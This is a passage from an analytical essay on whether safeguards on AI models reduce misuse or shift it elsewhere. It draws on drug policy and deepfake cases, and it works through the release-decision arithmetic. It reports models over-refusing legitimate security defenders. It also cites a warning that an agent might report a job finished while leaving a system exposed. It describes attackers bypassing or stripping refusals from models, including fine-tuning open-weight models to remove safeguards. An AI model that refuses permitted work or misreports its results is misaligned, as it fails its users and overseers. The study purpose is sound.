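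In Scotland and the Netherlands, overall suicide rates responded less to the change in the gas supply. *Crime as Opportunity* (Clark and Mayhew, 1989) attributed this to an underlying rise in suicide that hid the benefit, but acknowledged that the data were also compatible with people switching methods. Suicidal people are not attackers, and the comparison bears on only one point, that a strong motive to act doesn't guarantee that someone will use whatever method remains.

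Familiarity limits criminals in a similar way. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders who switch mostly choose places, targets and techniques that resemble the ones they know. When Sweden introduced new identity checks for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers who looked at a range of other crimes found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to them. Teenagers may not know where else to buy alcohol if the one shop that sold it to them stops.

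Ignorance of alternatives protects less against AI misuse, because most people who use one chatbot have heard of others. It may still matter when the substitute is an open-weight model that the user must choose, download and set up. A novice who needs a model's help to carry out a technical procedure also can't easily tell whether a weaker model's instructions are wrong.

### The price of switching

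In August 2010 Purdue Pharma added something like a safeguard to its painkiller OxyContin. The original pills released the opioid oxycodone slowly over twelve hours, and people who misused them crushed them to get the whole dose at once. The new pills turned gummy when crushed, and the company stopped shipping the old ones. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, searched monthly and quarterly statistics for the date when each trend most probably changed. Shipments of oxycodone stopped growing in the third quarter of 2010. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn in that quarter, which makes a general change in prescribing a less likely explanation. Heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, and the heroin death rate quadrupled over four years.

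Switching to heroin was easy. The price per pure gram had fallen from more than \$3,000 in 1981 to less than \$500 by 2012. Dealers had also spread into suburbs and small towns, where some took orders by telephone and sent a driver.

Evans and colleagues then divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone they had received before the reformulation and how many people were already dying from heroin, which they used as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths rose most in the states that were high on both measures. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) likewise found the largest increases in states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the reformulation in three of Evans and colleagues' four groups, but not in the states that were high on both measures.

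Evans and colleagues concluded that, nationally, a heroin death had replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. Their test supports only the weaker claim that they could not detect a change in the combined death rate. That result is consistent with complete replacement, but also with a modest benefit that the data were too noisy to reveal.

Most of the people who lost access to the old pill may not have turned to heroin. Evans and colleagues cite a survey of 244 people who entered treatment for OxyContin abuse after the change. About a third said they had switched to other drugs, and about 70 per cent of those had switched to heroin, which is less than a quarter of everyone surveyed. But even a small share of people can cancel the benefit of a safeguard if they switch to something more dangerous. If an analyst predicts that 90 out of 100 blocked users will give up, harm may still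 fall by less than 90 per cent, because the remaining ten may be the ones who would have done most of the damage.

Switching between hosted AI models often requires only a new account. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, so an attacker stopped by one model could look for another that is easier to defeat. For an opportunistic attacker, the strongest safeguard on the market therefore matters less than the weakest one on a model good enough for the job.

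### The risk of being caught

In street crime, moving elsewhere often adds risk. A thief in an unfamiliar neighbourhood doesn't know the exits, and drug dealers defend their territory against newcomers. Offenders may also overestimate how far a crackdown extends and avoid places where nobody is watching. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives this as one explanation for diffusion of benefits. Someone banned by one AI company might assume that the others are watching too.

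Attackers can lower their risk of being caught by switching to an open-weight model, because no provider monitors its use. Threats of punishment do little to deter people who expect to stay out of reach. Sandler notes that US laws from October 1984 that raised the penalties for terrorism had no statistically detectable effect on attacks against US targets, partly because most of those attacks took place abroad.

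If a strict filter sends careful attackers to models that nobody monitors, the provider loses its chance to notice what they are planning, and a block rate doesn't measure that loss. A provider that answers a harmless part of a suspicious request and watches the account might prevent more harm than one that refuses the whole request, but only if the monitoring works and somebody acts on the results.

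### When people switch and when they stop

Hijackers and OxyContin users switched, while so many people at risk of suicide did not. What the substitute offered explains this difference better than the strength of the motive does. A terrorist group could get most of what it wanted from a hijacking by kidnapping someone instead, and an OxyContin user could switch to heroin, another opioid. Their needs also lasted, since an addiction returns every day and an armed group can pursue its demands for years. After the change to household gas, many people at risk of suicide apparently had no method left that they would accept, and a suicidal crisis can pass before someone finds another.

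The comparisons within each case are more convincing than those between cases. Purdue changed its pill in every state on the same day, but deaths rose more in states where heroin was easier to buy. Older and younger men in England and Wales lost the same method but responded differently. This evidence is still weaker than an experiment, because states that had a heroin market before 2010 may have differed in other ways too.

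By these criteria, a fraudster who needs plausible letters probably resembles the OxyContin user, because the wish for money lasts and many models can write a letter. Someone who asks a chatbot for help in harassing a former partner after a quarrel may have calmed down before finding another tool. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon could be as persistent as any terrorist group, in which case the outcome depends almost entirely on the first premise. If no other source can supply the missing help, the novice can only bypass the safeguard, wait or choose a different weapon.

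### What AI companies can see

Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI threat report on misuse the company had detected on its services. It covers people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment. They asked for things like cover letters and answers to interview questions, which look innocent one at a time. Brown and colleagues regard this pattern as characteristic of the misuse in the 2025 threat reports from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Attackers who work like this may never be refused, so they don't have to choose between giving up and going elsewhere until the company notices the pattern across many requests and bans the account.

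A company can learn little from its own records about what a person does after a ban. It may recognise someone who returns under a new name, but those it catches are likely to be the less careful attackers. It can't follow someone who leaves, so a fraudster who has given up looks the same as one who has moved to a competitor or to a model on a private computer. A count of banned accounts is therefore evidence that the company is finding misuse, but the company can't tell from it whether a ban prevented ten frauds or moved them elsewhere.

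Researchers in other fields have filled this gap by asking people, as in the survey of OxyContin users. After a police operation against street prostitution in London, researchers learned that many of the women had taken up the work because it was an easy way to earn money, and gave it up altogether once it became riskier and more difficult. Researchers could similarly ask convicted fraudsters what they did after a chatbot refused them, and companies could compare their lists of banned accounts to see which users reappear on other services. Both methods would miss the attackers who are best at hiding, and so would probably underestimate the share who switch.

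## How users and other developers respond

Many of the people a safeguard stops are not attackers, and scenarios often leave them out. A security engineer who meets a refusal has much the same options as a fraudster. Scenarios also tend to end at the release, although other developers may modify an open-weight model, and the company may weaken its own safeguard once customers complain.

### Refusals to security defenders

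In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers can make identical requests. People who want to remove malicious software and people who want to spread it both have to ask how it works. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a March 2026 Scale Labs study by Campbell, Kale and colleagues, measured how often models refuse defenders. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2 per cent.

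| Prompts | Share refused (per cent) |
|---|---|
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5 |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2 |
| To Llama 3.3, an open-weight model | 6.6 |
| About making a system harder to attack | 43.8 |
| About analysing malicious software | 34.3 |
| About looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7 |
| About responding to an incident | 18.9 |
| About reading system logs | 0 |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5 |
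| Without such words | 11.2 |
| Saying that the work was authorised | 21.8 |
| Not saying so | 11.6 |

Students who explained that they were defenders got more refusals. When a prompt contained both an attack term and a statement of authorisation, the models refused half the time. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat such statements as signs of misuse, because attackers falsely claim authorisation to get past safeguards. To check whether the authorised requests were simply riskier, they removed the statements from refused prompts and tried again. The refusal rate for this group of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Some of the fall may be due to chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer the same prompt the next time.

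The true refusal rates are probably lower than those in the table. The researchers' software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm unable to". In a sample of 200 answers, it flagged half, while human readers found refusals in 35 per cent. Also, not every prompt was plainly defensive. One student, training for a competition, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, and there is some reason for caution with that request.

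The most important gap for a causal scenario is that nobody recorded what the students did after a refusal. The paper's methods section mentions comparing refusal rates with the teams' scores, but the results don't include that comparison. A student could reword the question or look up the answer. An AI agent doing security work on its own may not have these options, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as finished.

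Suppose a filter prevents four break-ins a year by turning attackers away. Defenders send the same model 1,000 requests, each about a flaw with a 5 per cent chance of leading to a break-in if left unfixed. The filter refuses 120 of these requests. If the defenders can't get help anywhere else, six extra break-ins follow (120 × 0.05), and the filter does more harm than good. If they fix 80 per cent of these flaws some other way, only 24 stay open, which adds about one break-in. Whether the filter does more good than harm therefore depends on how easily defenders, as well as attackers, can find a substitute. Defenders may find it harder than attackers do, because their employers can forbid them to use an unfiltered model.

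Developers can't predict how many safe requests a safeguard will refuse from the type of safeguard alone. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared a range of defences and found that the most cautious ones often refused safe requests, particularly those that sounded dangerous. Some defences refused many safe requests when paired with one model and few when paired with another. A developer therefore has to measure refusals for its own combination of model and defence, and then find out what customers do when their requests are refused.

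### Stable Diffusion 2

The open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion shows what can happen when customers dislike a safeguard. The start-up Stability AI released the first version in August 2022, trained on internet pictures that included pornography. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how people quickly began using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. By September, a new technique let them teach the model a person's face from three to five photographs, so they could target people who weren't celebrities.

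Stability AI released version 2 on 24 November. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* said the company had used an automated detector to remove adult content from the training data. The founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not safely contain both children and pornography, because people would combine them. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported that this explanation did not prevent accusations of censorship.

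The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) described the argument among users on the day of the release. Some complained that the company had "nerfed" the model. Others told them not to worry, because the earlier versions still worked and anyone could train the missing content back in. Mostaque agreed with the second point and compared the model to a pizza base that people could top with their own ingredients. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, a group called Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for unrestricted models.

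An analyst who read these reports could have written a fairly complete scenario that month. The baseline is a version 2 without the filter, and the period is the following year. In the last column, "yes" means a different answer would have changed how much the filter could achieve.

| Group | What an analyst could expect in November 2022 | What happened | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making sexual images | They already have version 1 and will keep using it | Version 1 stayed available and popular for this purpose | Yes |
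| Ordinary users | A strict filter will also remove harmless pictures, so some users will complain or stay with version 1 | Users complained at once, and few people built on version 2 | Yes |
| Other developers | Somebody will retrain version 2 on sexual images | A few did, but version 1 gave most of them no reason to bother | No |
| Stability AI | It depends on its users' goodwill, so it may loosen the filter or drop it from the next model | It loosened the filter within two weeks and appears to have dropped it in 2023 | Yes |

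The analyst would have known for certain that version 1 was still available, and could have seen the complaints within hours. The company's response was harder to foresee, although Mostaque's remark about the pizza base suggested that he did not consider the filter essential.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced the first loosening of the filter: "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters." The company explained that the original filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the training data, which made it harder to generate ordinary pictures of people. The filter uses a detector that scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the new version, the developers raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 for the last part of the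 training. The looser filter still removed the most obvious pornography but let through nearly all images whose scores left any doubt.

In July 2023 Stability AI released a successor, SDXL. Its technical report gave no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the model's popularity for making sexual images that the company had resumed training on such material, which is likely but not certain.

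If SDXL had kept the strict filter, people who wanted sexual images would have had to stay with an ageing model or do the retraining themselves. Because they could keep using version 1, filtering version 2 only denied them its improvements, such as larger and sharper pictures, for about eight months at most. The same filter would probably have prevented far more harm in August 2022, when no open-weight model of similar quality was available. OpenAI had filtered the training data of its hosted generator DALL-E 2, released that April, and had added checks on prompts, images and accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. But DALL-E 2 was hosted and had several safeguards, so its record can't show what filtering alone would have achieved.

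### What the search counts show

Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure the filter's effect on Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. They searched for three words that mark sexual content and counted the variants of each model that users had retrained and shared. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Search results for sexual content | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per ordinary variant | Ordinary variants |
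|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | at least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| Version 2 | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | at least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Judging by the last column, hardly anyone seems to have built on version 2 for any purpose, so the gap between 128 results and hundreds of thousands overstates the filter's success. Version 1 has about 200 times as many sexual variants as version 2, but also about 80 times as many ordinary ones. Only the remaining factor of about 2.5 reflects a shift away from sexual content in particular.

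The filter may have driven ordinary users away. Kamachee and colleagues quote one user who said that people abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual images, and that the shortage of people in the training data annoyed everybody. However, Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the component that interprets a prompt. Mostaque said this change, not the filter, had made the model worse at imitating artists and celebrities. Users might have left for either reason. The count for version 2 also includes version 2.1, so loosening the filter did not bring many of them back. Perhaps the looser filter was still too strict for them, or perhaps they had settled on version 1 and the tools others had built for it.

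The counts also cover more than abuse, since most sexual images on such a site need not show a real person. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual content in general indicates its use for abuse. They had legal and ethical reasons not to search for the abuse itself. They call the result a strong association and acknowledge that changes in the model's design or the community's preferences may have contributed.

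Even a perfect measurement of version 2 would not show that total misuse had fallen. Researchers would find no abuse of version 2 if everyone making abusive images with version 1 stayed with it, or if they all stopped. They would have to estimate abuse across all models to tell these cases apart.

Filtering looks less effective in laboratory tests than in the search counts. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note that other researchers later got sexually explicit images from version 2 despite its filter. Their own experiments tested the other option Mostaque described, removing pictures of children from the training data. The best of more than 20 automated methods found 94 per cent of the children, so it would miss millions in a dataset of billions of images. The researchers then asked the filtered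 models for a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and needed at most 12 prompts to get one with high probability. Retraining the model removed even this limited protection. Filtering also made the models less useful to ordinary users, because it made them worse at drawing things associated with children, such as playgrounds.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods for filtering children out of training data give limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. This conclusion assumes an adversary who is willing to retrain a model, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how many people would do so. The earlier view that data filtering holds up fairly well after an open release depends on many people not retraining the model.

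### Video generators

In 2025 open-weight models became good enough to make realistic video, and Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular model families for signs that developers had learned from the earlier case. The most popular family for sexual content was Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It accounted for 62 per cent of the sexual models they found on Civitai and an archive of that site, compared with 41 per cent of the ordinary ones.

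Alibaba had reported in a single sentence, without details, that it filtered Wan's training data for inappropriate content. An analyst who assumed from the Stable Diffusion counts that filtered models attract little misuse would have been wrong about Wan. Either Alibaba's filter was weak, or users found the model good enough to be worth retraining. Nobody outside the company can tell which, and most of the other developers disclosed even less. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

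Modified language models spread the same way modified image models do. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies, between January 2024 and March 2026. A scenario for an open-weight release should therefore include people who don't modify models themselves but use versions that others have modified.

### Whether friction helps when other models exist

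Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that developers have little reason to filter a new video generator if unfiltered ones are already available. They believe that friction, meaning extra effort that discourages people without making misuse impossible, still reduces harm. Many of those who make sexual images of others are teenagers with few technical skills, who may not look far for another tool. Kamachee and colleagues draw a parallel with piracy, where research found that legal sales rose by 11 to 14 per cent after search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though determined people could still find them.

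They also argue that early choices last, because people write guides and build tools around the first capable model and newcomers use what others are using. This seems right, but it supports a safeguard on the first model much more than one on its successors. By the time Stability AI filtered version 2, users had already formed habits around version 1.

One case suggests that a new model can add misuse even where older ones exist. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a steep rise in the number of models made to imitate particular people in August 2024, when Flux, a better image generator, came out. Stable Diffusion had already been available for two years, so the makers of these models apparently cared about quality or convenience. A safeguard on Flux might therefore have stopped some of them. However, a count of models doesn't show how many images people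 made with them.

The other case involved a hosted model, Grok Imagine, which xAI had deliberately allowed to produce sexual content. In late December 2025, users began using Grok's image-editing feature to make sexualised pictures of people without their consent, and Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Open-weight tools that could do the same had existed for years. Some of these users may have switched from those tools, but such a sudden surge is easier to explain if many had never used them and started only when they could simply ask a chatbot. The episode also shows that being able to monitor and block misuse of a hosted model helps only if the provider does so.

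Most evidence against friction comes from bans on websites. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitate real people. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the makers of abusive images significantly, "at least temporarily". But users had already begun to organise. They saved the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them under meaningless names to Hugging Face, a much larger platform for sharing AI models, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Kamachee and colleagues note that some remained there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Wagner and Cetinic observe in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) that a ban also can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

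Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the reporter found roughly a tenth of them on Hugging Face. The ban may have put most of the supply out of easy reach, although the rescued tenth may include the models people used most, and others may have survived in places where nobody looked. The models on Hugging Face were also harder to find, because searching for a celebrity's name no longer led to them. Kamachee and colleagues have this kind of friction in mind, but no one has measured how many people it stopped.

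In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured activity before and after an intervention. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sites for 48 weeks. For each section devoted to fake images, they estimated what would have happened without the law and the shutdown by combining data from other pornographic sections of the same site to match the fake-image section's earlier activity.

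Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. One site gained 737 posts and 111 new contributors a week. On another, posts labelled as AI-generated increased by about 103 a week, but those labelled "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly. A board on the anonymous forum 4chan gained about 3,300 posts. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 per cent were requests for somebody to make a sexual image of a person, often a classmate, colleague or girlfriend. These requests weaken the argument about unskilled teenagers, because people who can't operate the tools can ask a stranger to make the images for them.

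The study is strong evidence that the intervention did not stop the activity, but weaker evidence that the activity moved. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 130 a week. Its former users would have had to post more than five times as much to account for the increase on the first site alone. Posts on that site had also begun to rise in March, before the House voted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British one. Improving AI tools are another possible explanation. Most of the comparison sections contained ordinary pornography, so better tools would have raised activity mainly in the AI sections, which would have looked like an effect of the shutdown.

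Closing a website also differs from filtering a model, because people who lose a forum keep their tools and pictures and need only a new place to post. A filter denies them the tool itself, unless an older or modified model will do. For someone deciding whether to filter a new video generator, the surge on Grok is therefore more relevant evidence than the closure of MrDeepfakes, and it favours the view that friction reduces misuse. The filter's effect would depend on how much better the new model is than the unfiltered ones.

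### When a safeguard makes a developer less careful

A company that trusts its safeguard may relax other precautions. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is a driver who goes faster in a safer car. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that AI safety features can likewise lead operators to take more risk. Suppose a filter halves the average harm per user, and the company therefore opens the model to three times as many people. If the new users are like the old ones, total harm rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

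Opening a model to more users because it has a filter may not be a mistake, since the new users may gain more than the victims lose. But an analyst who assumes the number of users stays fixed will credit the filter with a reduction in misuse that never happens. The analyst will make the same error by assuming other precautions stay fixed if the company responds to a good test result by reviewing fewer suspicious accounts or shortening the trial period before a release.

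How strongly a developer reacts to a safeguard should depend on how much fear of harm was holding it back. *Notes on risk compensation* conjectures that risk compensation is weak while safety concerns barely restrain AI companies, and grows once they have dangerous systems they would otherwise withhold. Stability AI released its first model with so little protection that adding a filter could hardly have led the company to take more risk. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld Fable 5's predecessor from the public, so the safeguards on Fable 5 probably did affect who got access. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a mathematical model of competing developers in which better safety techniques don't always make systems safer, because companies can use them to pursue more performance.

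Companies may also rely on each other's precautions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how the creator of a general-purpose AI system interacts with specialists who adapt it for uses such as medicine. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no rules at all, because a creator who expects the specialists to add protections has less reason to pay for its own. In the model, suitable standards for both sides avoid this problem and can improve both safety and performance. The result is theoretical, but a developer can check before release whether the businesses that will build on its system are relying on its safeguard in place of precautions they would otherwise take themselves.

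## Finding the facts on which the release decision turns

A full scenario raises more questions than a developer can investigate before launch. The outcome may depend on how many fraudsters switch to another model, how many security engineers the filter turns away, whether someone retrains the model, and whether the company later loosens the filter. Many of the answers would not change what the developer should do. The questions worth investigating are about decisive facts, which are uncertain facts that could plausibly turn out in a way that changes the release decision.

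### From a scenario to a short list

The analyst lists the steps between release and harm and, for each step, the uncertain fact it depends on most. The table shows these steps and facts for a hosted model that can write investment scams and has a filter against them.

| Step | Uncertain fact | Evidence | When the developer can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter refuses a fraudster | Share of harmful requests it blocks | Test requests | Before release |
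| The fraudster looks for a bypass | Hours needed to find one | Paid testers | Before release, roughly |
| Somebody publishes a bypass | How long copies keep working | Bounty reports, public forums | After release |
| The fraudster tries another model | Whether a free model writes equally good letters | The same requests sent to rival models | Before release, but the answer changes |
| The fraudster gives up | Share who would not have found another way | Interviews with convicted fraudsters | Hardly at all |
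| The filter refuses honest customers | Share who can't do the work another way | Complaints, surveys | After release |

For each fact, the analyst estimates a plausible range and calculates the break-even value, at which two release options are equally good if everything else stays at its best estimate. A fact is decisive if the break-even value falls inside its range. Otherwise, the developer can stop investigating that fact, however uncertain its exact value is.

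The ranges often have to come from experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide a scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They ask experts for a most likely value and an interval for each of these quantities. They also suggest aiming new tests at the largest sources of uncertainty. This is a good way to improve the risk estimate, but the most uncertain quantity is not always the one that matters to the decision.

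### What it is worth to find out

Suppose a developer measures benefit and harm in the same unit, and restricting a hosted model to vetted users would give a net benefit of 4. Releasing it to everybody would bring benefits of 10, but also harm of 30 if a bypass spreads. The developer puts the chance of that at 0.3, so release has an expected net benefit of 1 (10 − 0.3 × 30), and restricted access is better.

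The break-even value for the chance of a bypass spreading is 0.2, because release is then worth 4 (10 − 0.2 × 30), the same as restricted access. If the developer thinks the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the decision depends on whether it is above or below 0.2. The break-even value for the harm is 20 (10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4). If experts disagree about whether the harm would be 25 or 35, restricted access is better either way, because both values are above 20.

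Now suppose the developer could learn in advance whether a bypass will spread. There is a 0.3 probability that it will, in which case the developer restricts the model and gets 4, and a 0.7 probability that it won't, in which case the developer releases the model and gets 10. The expected result rises from 4 to 8.2 (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10), so finding out is worthwhile if the effort and any delay lower the result by no more than 4.2. Learning whether the harm would be 25 or 35 has no value, because the developer would make the same choice either way.

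Economists and engineers call this quantity the value of information. Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints his example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. In the example, learning the lowest rival bid would double the company's expected profit. Learning the cost, which managers might naturally study first, would raise it by less than 4 per cent.

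No real test can tell a developer for certain whether a bypass will spread. Suppose testers find a bypass in 80 per cent of the cases where one would later spread, and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. If the developer releases the model only when they find nothing, the expected result is about 6.3, so the test is worth 2.3. If the testers catch only 30 per cent of the dangerous cases, the test still provides some information but is worth nothing for this decision. Finding no bypass would lower the chance of one spreading from 0.3 to 0.25, which is still above the break-even value, so the developer would restrict the model whatever the testers reported.

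Checking facts one at a time can also miss two that would change the decision only in combination. Suppose the chance of a bypass spreading could be as low as 0.22 and the harm as low as 25. Neither value alone is low enough to make release the better choice, but if both are that low, release is worth 4.5 (10 − 0.22 × 25) and beats restricted access. An analyst should therefore also test plausible extremes together.

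### Facts that only a release can reveal

Nobody can fully measure before a launch how quickly a bypass will spread among real users, but the developer can still act on the answer after launch if the release is reversible. In the same example, suppose the developer opens the model to everybody for the first tenth of the period, and any bypass that will spread does so visibly in that time. If none spreads, the release continues and is worth the full 10. If one does, the open release produces 1 in benefits and 3 in harm, and the developer then returns to restricted access for the remaining nine-tenths, which is worth 3.6. The average is about 7.5 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1.6), nearly as good as knowing in advance.

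This result depends on being able to withdraw the model before most of the harm happens. The result would be much worse if the bypass appeared late, or if a single conversation gave an attacker everything they needed. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, so release is still worth only 1. When a hosted model's provider could resolve an uncertainty by watching its users, an open-weight developer facing the same uncertainty has a reason to investigate further or hold back.

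The developer also has to notice the bypass and act on it. AISI recommends estimating risk continuously during deployment, for example through repeated testing or a programme that pays people to report bypasses, so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards or change the release when the estimated risk becomes unacceptable. A trigger for withdrawal should specify the measurement, the level that requires action, the person responsible and the deadline. A developer that sets the level in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result once customers depend on the model.

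Some facts will stay unknown, such as how many refused fraudsters gave up for good. The developer has to rely on judgement about these, or find an option that is acceptable for any plausible value. Restricting access to vetted users can be such an option, because it then matters much less how many anonymous fraudsters would have given up.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The break-even test works only on facts someone has thought to include. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to get such facts from experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would greatly change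 that probability, and said what it would become if each event happened. Linking the events in chronological order produces a conditional tree.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria, and eight superforecasters judged how much each answer would change their view of the extinction risk. The score weights the size of the change by how likely it is. Nine of the 13 questions compared with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The sample was small, and the superforecasters made some of their forecasts in under a minute. Even the best question would have resolved only about 6 per cent of their uncertainty.

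McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures changes in belief, whereas Howard's measures improvements in decisions. News that raises the chance of a bypass from 0.3 to 0.9 changes beliefs a lot, but it doesn't improve the decision of a developer who was going to restrict the model anyway. To use the method for a release decision, an interviewer could ask about serious misuse within a year, separately for each release option, and keep the events that would change which option is best.

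The events in a conditional tree also don't have to be causes. A surge in online searches for jailbreaks might predict misuse, but blocking the searches would not necessarily prevent it. Such an event could be a trigger for withdrawal but would be a poor target for a safeguard. The full process is laborious, and the researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

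### The costliest steps in a cyberattack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for important facts by examining what attackers spend. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven representative types of attack, such as phishing and malicious software.

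To find out which stages were expensive, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware. The experts estimated the working days and other expenses for each stage. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of the total.

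| Stage | Average share of the cost (per cent) | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software or other tools | 35.9 | 9 |
| Researching the target | 19.2 | 7 |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 17.6 | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw to get in | 9.8 | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8.3 | 4 |
| Controlling the software remotely | 6.4 | 3 |
| Installing it | 3.2 | 2 |

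By these averages, an AI model that halved the cost of preparing the tools would reduce the total cost of an attack by about 18 per cent, while one that made installation free would reduce it by only about 3 per cent. A developer with limited time should therefore first test how much the model helps with preparation, and a safeguard there would probably matter more than one on installation.

However, a stage that is easy for an expert can be impossible for a beginner. The estimates assume an attacker as skilled as a typical security expert at Google, so they could hide a step that stops most novices. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the likelihood of success at each step than on its cost. This approach would reveal such a step if the experts gave separate estimates for novices. A single case can also change the averages considerably. Without the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which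 spies got into many organisations through a software update, the share for the final aim falls from 17.6 to 11 per cent.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40 per cent of the tasks that involved avoiding detection, but in only about 6 per cent of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that common safety tests paid too little attention to skills such as evasion. The result for exploiting vulnerabilities was soon out of date. By April 2026, about a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A developer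 may be able to use the same list of bottlenecks for years, but it has to repeat the measurements for every new model.

### gpt-oss: measuring before an irreversible release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. OpenAI could not recall the models once they were released, so it had to establish the decisive facts beforehand. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a skilled attacker downloads the larger model, removes its refusals, and trains it further to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The attacker can spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

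In this scenario, refusal training does not reduce misuse, because the attacker removes it. The release decision therefore depends on how capable the model becomes afterwards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could raise the model to its "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

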